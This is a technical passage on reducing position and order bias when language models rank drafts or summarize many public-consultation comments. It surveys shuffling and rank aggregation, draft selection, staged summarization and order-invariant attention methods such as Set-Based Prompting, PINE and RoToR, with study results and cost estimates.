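A model that ranks drafts returns an order instead of numbers. Rankings from several runs can disagree in ways that have no obvious midpoint. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, proposed a method called permutation self-consistency:

1. Shuffle the list many times, keeping the instructions the same, and have the model rank each shuffled copy.
2. Measure the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs of items that they put in opposite order. Statisticians call this the Kendall tau distance.
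3. Return the ranking with the smallest total distance to all the model's rankings, known as the Kemeny ranking.

Suppose three shuffles of three drafts produce the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and B-A-C. B-A-C differs from the first in the order of A and B, differs from the second in the order of A and C, and matches the third, for a total distance of 2. A-B-C and B-C-A each have a total of 3, and the other possible rankings have higher totals. B-A-C has the lowest total, so it is the Kemeny ranking and becomes the combined result. Finding the Kemeny ranking becomes very hard in the worst case as lists grow, but fast exact and approximate programs exist, and they need no further model calls.

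Tang and colleagues tested the method on tasks with known answers, using 20 shuffles. Seven models sorted ten sums by value, sorted ten words alphabetically and put the scrambled sentences of math problems in order. The table shows the correlation with the correct order for five of the models, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The median of the 20 single runs is before each arrow, and the combined ranking's score is after it.

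| Model | Sentences | Words | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 21.3 | 41.3 → 59.9 | 8.7 → 24.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.7 → 65.3 | 55.3 → 74.2 | 34.7 → 52.9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 61.1 → 71.2 | 74.6 → 81.0 | 27.9 → 31.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.1 → 88.4 | 85.9 → 88.1 | 64.0 → 75.2 |
| GPT-4 | 88.4 → 90.5 | 89.9 → 92.0 | 83.5 → 89.6 |

Scores rose in all 21 combinations of model and task. The weakest models gained most, and GPT-4 gained between 2 and 6 points. The models date from 2023, so the size of these gains is weak evidence of what to expect from current models, which start from a higher level and have less room to improve.

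In the second test, models sorted search results by how well they answered a query. This was closer to ranking drafts, because the items were passages of text and relevance was a matter of human judgment. The combined ranking beat the median of the ordinary runs in 14 of 16 settings, and in 13 of those it also beat the best of up to three ordinary runs. GPT-4's largest gain was from 72.0 to 78.5 on a 100-point scale. Both clear losses were less than a point and came from RankVicuna, whose training had already made it fairly insensitive to order.

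Five shuffles delivered on average 67% of the improvement from twenty. Raising the model's randomness was no substitute for shuffling.

Tang and colleagues also proved that the combined ranking converges on the true one as the number of shuffles grows. The proof assumes that some items always come out in the right relative order and that the rest come out in random order. Shuffling makes this assumption plausible for errors caused by a draft's position, but not for a model that misjudges the same draft in every order. In that case, the combined ranking converges on the model's mistake. In the city's case, the true ranking is the one the courier would choose, and shuffling can't recover it if the model misreads the courier's comment.

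A test by Du from September 2026 shows that combining rankings can make the result less fair. Two small models ranked films and short videos presented in four different orders. Du combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives each item points for its place in every ranking, and then measured how fairly the result divided the top places between popular and niche items, given how relevant each kind was to the user. With both models, the combined ranking was on average fairer for films and less fair for videos than a single ranking from the original order.

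Du also tested a way to save calls. The system ran two orders for every list and added four more only where the first two disagreed most. Adding them for a quarter of the lists took three calls per list on average instead of six. In 7 of 12 settings, some other policy that used no more calls did at least as well on both fairness and relevance, and better on one of them. The alternatives tested included picking the lists for extra runs at random.

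One likely reason is that instability across two orders is only weakly correlated with instability in new ones, as described earlier. Starting from four orders instead of two clearly strengthened the correlation in only one of the four combinations of model and dataset, where it rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In another it fell from 0.10 to 0.05. The city should therefore fix the number of orders beforehand and use it for every resident, rather than stopping early when the first two rankings agree. Du's models were small, so larger ones might give more reliable warnings.

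### Choosing among drafts written in different orders

Paragraphs cannot be averaged like numbers. If one order yields a paragraph about late buses and lost customers, and another yields one about late buses and a school crossing, no formula produces a paragraph midway between them. The city can still keep both and use predicted votes to choose one.

The Habermas Machine's predecessor at Google DeepMind drew a new random order of opinions for each draft. A 2026 dissertation, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reports that the Habermas Machine's developers made about 20 random orders of the opinions behind each prompt, partly to reduce order effects, which turned 301 prompts into 6,020. This account is second-hand. The groups had three to six opinions, and three opinions have only six possible orders, so the smallest groups cannot have had 20 different ones. A dataset with 20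 orders per question also does not imply that the working system used 20 orders to write each group's statement.

An invented example shows the effect of reshuffling the comments for every draft. Only one resident mentions the November flooding. A draft has a 5% chance of including her point if her comment is near either end of the list and a 1% chance if it is in the middle half. The next table gives the chance that at least one of 32 drafts mentions the flooding, assuming the drafts are independent.

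| Order of the list | Chance that a draft mentions the flooding |
|---|---|
| Same order every time, her comment near an end | 81% |
| Same order every time, her comment in the middle | 28% |
| New shuffle for each draft | 62% |

If the order is fixed, the position of her submission largely determines whether a draft mentions flooding. Reshuffling the submissions gives every resident with an equally unusual point the same 62% chance of having it included in a draft. Whether that draft is chosen then depends on the predicted votes, and it may well lose, since 299 people did not ask for flooding to be mentioned.

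*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) provides evidence that selection improves statements. Llama 3.1 8B wrote four drafts from a prompt containing all the participants' opinions. The researchers then gave the same model one participant's opinion at a time and measured how improbable each draft's wording was under the model. They kept the draft that scored best for its least satisfied participant. On this measure, where lower is better, the chosen drafts averaged 6.35. A prompt-based version of the Habermas Machine, which also used four drafts but added a round of critiques, averaged 9.67.

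The comparison covered only three questions, and it favors the simpler method because that method selected drafts using the same measure used to score the results. In a separate check against 42 people's ratings of statements on abortion, the measure correlated only weakly with people's preferences. Blair and Larson's experiment supports choosing among several drafts, but it does not show that doing so reduces order effects, because they did not vary the order of the opinions.

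### Merging the drafts

The city could instead ask a model to merge drafts based on different comment orders into one paragraph. The model may favor the first or last draft in its prompt, as one apparently did when it combined five other models' answers. But with five drafts instead of 300 comments, the city could test all 120 possible orders in an audit.

Merging also changes which points survive, even without any slot effect. Suppose a point has a 30% chance of appearing in each draft. If the merging model keeps only points found in at least three of five drafts, the point survives 16% of the time. If the model keeps every point found in any draft, it survives 83% of the time. For a point with a 70% chance per draft, the figures are 84% and nearly 100%. A merged paragraph is therefore not an average of the drafts. Rare points are already missing from most drafts, and an instruction to "keep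 the common themes" makes them even less likely to survive.

Nobody has scored the merged text, so the city should put it through the same predicted vote as the original drafts and keep it only if it wins.

### One random shuffle

The measure that takes the least computation is to shuffle the file once and write a single paragraph. This is formally enough for permutation invariance, because a random shuffle makes every order equally likely, whatever the starting order. The probability of each possible paragraph therefore doesn't depend on the original order, and submitters gain no advantage by filing on the last day or choosing a name that begins with A.

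Shuffling gives every comment the same chance of a good slot, but it doesn't remove the effect of position. Some comment still ends up in slot 150, and the model treats it as it would any other comment there. If the resident's comment about flooding lands in a bad slot, it is still at a disadvantage.

Shuffling spreads a large group's comments almost evenly through the list. If 30 of the 300 comments come from traders, an average of ten land in the first third, usually between five and fifteen. A small group's comments are more often spread unevenly. If three comments come from wheelchair users, all three fall outside the first third in 29% of shuffles.

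The city also has to show that it drew only once, because staff could otherwise reshuffle until they got a paragraph they liked. To do this, it could commit in advance to deriving the random seed, the number that determines the shuffle, from a public lottery result after the deadline.

Blair and Larson analyze a different kind of lottery, which draws among finished statements. They choose each statement's probability to maximize the product of all participants' expected utilities. As a result, no group, whatever its size, could assign its proportional share of the probability to statements it chooses and make some member better off without making another worse off.

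Suppose 180 residents want only a statement in favor of the lane, and 120 want only one against it. The lottery then picks the first statement with a probability of 60% and the second with 40%. Shuffling the list doesn't guarantee these probabilities. If the model writes in favor of the lane whatever the order, the 120 opponents have no chance of getting their statement, even though each had the same chance as everyone else of being in slot 1.

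Blair and Larson's lottery is hard to use at full scale because the number of possible statements grows exponentially with their length. They checked the guarantee on an artificial example with 81 possible statements. Restricting the choice to a manageable set keeps the guarantee within that set, but they prove that the loss compared with the full set can be arbitrarily large. They also advise treating the resulting statements as material for discussion rather than as binding decisions. That advice suits a consultation, where publishing one side's statement as the residents' view would mislead readers even if the lottery was fair.

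### The cost in model calls

The table compares the options for 300 residents and 32 drafts, assuming about 200 tokens per comment or draft and 100 tokens of instructions per scoring or ranking prompt.

| Step | Model calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Write one paragraph from one shuffle | 1 | 60,000 |
| Write 32 drafts, each from a new shuffle | 32 | 1.9 million |
| Score every draft separately for every resident | 9,600 | 4.8 million |
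| Rank all drafts in one prompt per resident, with a separate order for each | 300 | 2.0 million |
| The same with five orders per resident | 1,500 | 10 million |
| The same with 20 orders per resident | 6,000 | 40 million |

Separate scoring needs by far the most calls, but its prompts are short, so it uses about half as many input tokens as ranking with five orders per resident. It also needs no correction for list position, because each draft is scored alone. Ranking with one order per resident uses even fewer input tokens, and it is a reasonable choice when the city needs only the overall winner, because the slot effects mostly cancel across residents. If the city wants to tell the courier which draft suits him best, it needs separate scores or several orders for him alone.

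Drawing a new order for each draft doesn't add to the 32 calls the city would make anyway. It can still raise the bill, because many providers charge less when a prompt begins with text they have recently processed, and the city loses most of that discount when it reshuffles the list.

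## Changing the pipeline or the model

Repeated shuffling requires an extra run for every order. The city can also try to reduce order effects within a single pass through the comments by changing the instructions, splitting the task into stages or altering how the model processes a list.

### Instructions

The simplest remedy to try is an extra sentence in the prompt. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, the current version of their parliamentary study, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) told five models to "give equal attention to all speakers in your summary". The instruction had no significant effect on speaking-order bias in any of them. It also made GPT-5 represent speakers less well throughout the debate, with fitted scores for the first speaker, the midpoint and the last speaker falling by a third or more, to 0.32, 0.28 and 0.24. The paper does not explain this drop.

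Instructions that named a part of the input did somewhat better. Wan and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the top, middle or bottom documents. The middle prompt made summaries more faithful to the middle documents on two of five datasets. But the model did not follow these prompts reliably. On medical papers, for example, the prompt about the top documents helped the middle ones most. Ravaut and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on documents whose main points come late, and found that asking it to pay attention to the middle as well worked better than either of two methods that split up the text.

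These results conflict less than they seem to. Wan and colleagues measured faithfulness, which can improve for the middle documents even if the summary includes no more of them, whereas the parliamentary score also depends on inclusion and credit. The tasks also differ, since "focus on the middle" identifies which of five or ten documents to emphasize, while "equal attention" requires the model to divide a short text among about 25 speakers.

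Directing the model to one region of the input also moves the advantage instead of removing it. The city would first need an audit to find which residents' submissions its model underweights, and then another to check that the new prompt had not overcorrected.

### Summarizing in stages

Cunningham and colleagues' one-level method condenses each speech under fixed headings before the model summarizes the debate. The two-level method adds a step in between. The model summarizes all the issues, positions, arguments and proposals in four separate prompts, one for each category, and then combines the four summaries. For the bus-lane consultation, the one-level method would take 301 calls and the two-level method 305.

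The table gives fitted scores for the first speaker, the midpoint and the last speaker, calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

| Model | Flat | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.18, 0.22 | 0.44, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
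| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

Using two levels flattened the curve for every model, but in different ways. With Claude Sonnet 4, the first speaker's score fell by about a sixth, while speakers in the middle and at the end gained more than the first speaker lost. Averaged over the whole debate, the fitted score rose from about 0.23 to 0.28. Claude Haiku 4.5's curve became flatter mainly because early speakers' scores fell, and Phi-4 represented all speakers about equally badly.

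One level of hierarchy was much less dependable. It worked well for GPT-5 but made the two small models favor the last speakers far more. Phi-4's score for the last speaker rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while its score for the midpoint stayed at 0.08. The coefficients show less bias toward early speakers in all five models only with two levels, although Cunningham and colleagues write that their hierarchical methods reduce this bias consistently.

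This is probably because the combining step still takes a list as input. With one level, the list has one entry per speaker in speaking order, so the last speaker still comes last. With two levels, the final prompt contains four themes, and a late speaker's points can appear in all of them. The four prompts before it still list every speaker in order, so the method reduces order effects but doesn't rule them out.

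Phi-4's hierarchical summaries reduced order bias, which made it possible to compare how well they represented different parties. They represented speakers from left-of-center parties better than those from other parties. Speakers of less widely used languages remained at a disadvantage with every method.

Earlier tests of hierarchical summarization had worse results. Ravaut and colleagues cut long documents into blocks of about 1,500 words, summarized each block and then summarized the summaries. This worked very well on scientific papers but seemed to harm summaries of government reports, news and screenplays. Overall, it significantly improved Mistral-7B's summaries but not GPT-3.5's. Cunningham and colleagues argue that splitting helps when the pieces are meaningful units, such as the sections of a paper or the speeches in a debate, and fails when the cuts are arbitrary.

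Wan and colleagues split their input by document or section, had GPT-4o summarize each piece, and then had it merge the summaries, either two at a time or all at once. The results were less faithful than those from the ordinary prompt on every dataset. Each stage rewrites the previous stage's output, so a mistake about one resident's comment can enter early and remain in the final text.

The three studies also used different measures, and a staged summary could credit more people while describing some of them less accurately. The city should therefore check how many people the summary credits and how accurately it describes them before adopting the method.

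Both earlier studies also tried incremental summarization, in which the model summarizes the first part and then updates the summary with each new part. Wan and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended either to keep its existing summary, which kept it faithful to the first document, or to concentrate on the last one. In a consultation, incremental summarization would therefore replace one order effect with another.

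When comments are summarized in batches, an unusual point has to be kept at every stage. Suppose the resident's comment about flooding has a 40% chance of making it from a batch of 50 into the batch summary, and the final step keeps such a point 20% of the time. It then reaches the paragraph 8% of the time. Whether that is better than flat summarization depends on the model, which may be more likely to keep her comment from a list of 50 than from a list of 300. With six batch summaries, the final list is short enough to rotate in six runs.

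### Removing order from the model's input

Some methods change the transformer itself rather than the prompts or the stages of the pipeline. They alter the causal mask and the position numbers, the two parts of the network that make its output depend on the order of its input.

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, introduced Set-Based Prompting, which works on an existing model without further training:

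1. Markers in the prompt show where each comment begins and ends.
2. Every comment's position numbers start from the same value, as if each came directly after the instructions.
3. The mask blocks attention between comments. A word can use the instructions and the earlier words of its own comment, but nothing from anyone else's.
4. Text after the list, including the summary that the model writes, can use every comment. Its numbering continues from the end of the longest one.

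The table shows a prompt with two very short comments, "buses late" and "keep our parking", treating each word as one token.

| Word | Normal position | Earlier words it can use | Set-Based position | Earlier words it can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize | 1 | none | 1 | none |
| buses | 2 | Summarize | 2 | Summarize |
| late | 3 | Summarize, buses | 3 | Summarize, buses |
| keep | 4 | Summarize, buses, late | 2 | Summarize |
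| our | 5 | all four | 3 | Summarize, keep |
| parking | 6 | all five | 4 | Summarize, keep, our |
| Summary | 7 | all six | 5 | all six |

In the normal prompt, swapping the comments changes the position number of each of their five words and which words each one can use. With Set-Based Prompting, neither changes for any word, so when the model processes "Summary", it averages the same vectors with the same weights. The same is true at every layer, so every possible summary has the same probability in both orders.

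Both changes are necessary. If the comments shared position numbers but the model kept its ordinary mask, "keep" could still attend to "buses late" when "keep" came second. Blocking attention between comments without changing the numbers would still leave the last comment closest to the summary.

However, this gives the model input unlike anything in its training. With 300 comments, 300 tokens would share each of the first few position numbers. This did limited harm in McIlroy-Young and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. Accuracy usually stayed within the range that reordering the options produced, although for Llama 3 models it was about as low as with their worst order. In a test with ten documents, processing them in a few parallel groups worked better than processing all ten in parallel.

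Longer lists are much harder. In *RoToR*, Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025) repeated the "lost in the middle" test with Llama 3.1 8B. They compared Set-Based Prompting with PINE and their own method, RoToR, both described below. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the tested positions of the document containing the answer.

| Documents | Unmodified | Set-Based Prompting | PINE | RoToR |
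|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.6 | 42.5 | 58.8 | 61.5 |
| 20 | 52.7 | 26.3 | 55.7 | 60.0 |
| 30 | 52.8 | 14.1 | 54.3 | 59.2 |

Set-Based Prompting gave exactly the same accuracy at every position, but with 30 documents it answered only one question in seven correctly. A city that used it on 300 comments might get a very poor summary, even though the order of the comments would not affect it.

### Training a model to ignore order

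Training can help a model adapt to the new kind of input. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) remove the position numbers and causal mask from a pretrained model, which leaves it unable to distinguish any word order. They then add position numbers that restart for each item in a set, and a mask that blocks attention between items.

The mask in the last step is needed because the comments share position numbers. The pair "buses are good" and "parking is bad" has the same words at the same positions as the pair "buses are bad" and "parking is good". Without the mask, the model could not tell which adjective belonged to which comment.

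Unlike Set-Based Prompting, Set-LLM also lets the model use the comments when it processes the instructions that precede them. The model also uses the instructions when it processes each comment, so over several layers some information can pass indirectly between comments in a way that does not depend on their order.

Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice datasets. On a set of science questions, an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B was right 55% of the time on average but answered only 24% of the questions correctly in every order. Set-LLM scored 58% on both measures, and 65% when it was first trained on general instructions. Across all models and datasets, a single run of Set-LLM beat a majority vote over the possible orders in 16 of 20 comparisons.

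A larger comparison from November 2026 also supports building invariance into training. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind the original "lost in the middle" study) tested eight remedies on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that chooses one of several listed options without writing any text. Blocking attention between options ("tree attention") removed order sensitivity completely. It lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points when added to a finished model, but did not lower it when the model was trained with it. Showing the model each training question in several orders had little effect.

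Their tests included lists of up to 151 options, so long lists do not always cause the collapse that Yoon and colleagues observed. But the options were short, and the model only had to pick one. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same combination of shared positions and blocked attention to models that process images as well as text. No model in these experiments or those on Set-LLM had to write a paragraph combining hundreds of opinions.

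### Letting the comments interact

Blocking attention between comments prevents a model from processing one in the light of another. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called PINE, which instead lets every comment use all the others. When the model processes the courier's comment, PINE numbers the positions as if that comment came last. It orders the others by how strongly the courier's comment would attend to them without position information, with the most relevant ones closest. PINE arranges the comments separately for the words of the summary, using the same method. It repeats this in every layer and attention head, and never uses the original order.

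PINE needs no training. With Llama 3 70B, it raised accuracy by 1.2 points with ten documents and lowered it by 2.0 points with twenty. It helped much more when models judged which of two answers to a reasoning problem was better, raising the same model's accuracy from 78.9% to 87.6%. It took about twice as long as normal with two answers and eight times as long with twenty documents, although Wang and colleagues had not optimized their code.

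The guarantee can also fail in practice because limited numerical precision can give two documents the same attention score. In Yoon and colleagues' test with 30 documents, PINE could not distinguish 42% of them by score, so the original order could determine which came first.

RoToR avoids most ties by sorting the comments once, by default in a form of alphabetical order. Suppose the four bus-lane comments sort as "buses", "crossing", "loading", "parking". When the model processes "loading", RoToR rotates the list to "parking", "buses", "crossing", "loading", so that "loading" comes last. When the model writes the summary, it uses the sorted list unrotated. With 30 documents, RoToR took 43% less time than PINE.

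RoToR's accuracy was higher than PINE's in most of these tests, but the results depended on the model. With Qwen1.5-4B and 30 documents, RoToR averaged 44.7%, compared with 47.0% for the unmodified model. On general-knowledge questions with four options, RoToR lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 65.5% to 62.8%. Some of those questions include options such as "none of the above", which have to appear in a particular place in the list. Yoon and colleagues recovered the loss by running both the modified and unmodified model and generally keeping the more confident answer, but this brings back some order sensitivity.

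For a consultation, the bigger problem is that fixed sorting can be unfair to residents. A comment that sorts first is always in the first position when the model writes its summary. If the model favors that position, the resident who wrote the comment benefits every time, and people could learn to begin their comments with "A". The city could get the same kind of invariance from any model by sorting its spreadsheet alphabetically, but with the same problem. A random shuffle at least gives every comment an equal chance of being first.

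The sorting has to happen outside the model's ordinary processing. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer with only causal attention layers cannot learn to put a shuffled list back into a standard order, because the causal mask stops later tokens from passing the necessary information to earlier ones.

### What these methods require

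Set-Based Prompting, Set-LLM, PINE and RoToR all change calculations inside the network, so the city would need a model whose weights it can download and whose code it can modify. Providers that offer a model only through a website or a standard programming interface do not normally allow this. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also had to write separate code for each family of models.

The prompt needs changes too. If it numbers the comments 1 to 300 by their place in the file, the labels reintroduce the order. A name or reference number that stays with each resident when the file is reordered avoids this. If one comment replies to another, the city can treat the two as a single item to keep them together and in the right order.

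Even a correct implementation may not give identical results, because computers round each sum. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and these differences grow from layer to layer. Egressy and Stühmer trained Set-LLM with 16-bit numbers but tested it with 32-bit ones, which are slower to process, and observed no inconsistencies.

### Correcting the attention scores

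Attention sorting, a method from 2023, leaves the model unchanged but needs access to its attention weights. It records how much attention each document receives as the model begins its answer, moves the documents with the most attention to the end, and repeats the process, which takes a lot of computation. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether one round would be enough if the attention scores were first corrected for position. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments.

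The system used the many documents that were irrelevant to the question to estimate how much attention a document gets from its position alone, then subtracted that amount from every score. The input had about 28,000 tokens, and one document contained the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Method | Llama 2, 32K version | YaRN version, 64K |
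|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One round | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One round, corrected | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five rounds | 95.5 | 70.7 |

The correction changed nothing for the first model, which had little left to gain after one round. It helped the second model, which strongly favored the end of the input, but closed only 37% of the gap between one round and five. That figure may be too high, because the correction's settings were chosen on the same questions used for the final scores.

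These are old models. The method also suits a consultation poorly, because its correction assumes that most of the input is irrelevant, but all 300 comments are relevant to the city's summary. Moving the comments that receive the most attention to a favored position could also strengthen any preferences the model already has.

### Longer reasoning

Turning on a reasoning mode requires no access to the model's weights, and in Li and colleagues' document test it made the accuracy of two DeepSeek models nearly the same at every position. This may be because the model can copy or restate a relevant passage in its reasoning, which brings the passage closer to the answer. But Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning did not prevent large drops in accuracy when the question was in the middle of similar questions.

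A summary would need many more notes, because they would have to cover all 300 comments instead of one. At 20 words each, the notes would come to 6,000 words, or about 8,000 tokens, which is 40 times the length of the finished paragraph. The notes would also form a new list, so if the model wrote them in file order, the summary could favor some positions in that list just as it might have in the original file.

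There is only thin, indirect evidence on whether reasoning reduces order effects when models combine many items. Reasoning modes help models count items in long inputs, but accuracy still falls as the number of items grows. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step moderately improved multiple-choice accuracy with both ordinary prompts and Set-Based Prompting. They ran this small test once and did not measure whether the extra steps reduced order effects. GPT-5, which normally reasons before it answers, had one of the flatter curves in the parliamentary debates, but it differs from the other models in many other ways.

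The city could test the effect of reasoning directly by running the same model on the same shuffled lists with reasoning on and off, keeping the summary length the same, and comparing inclusion rates by slot and variance across orders.
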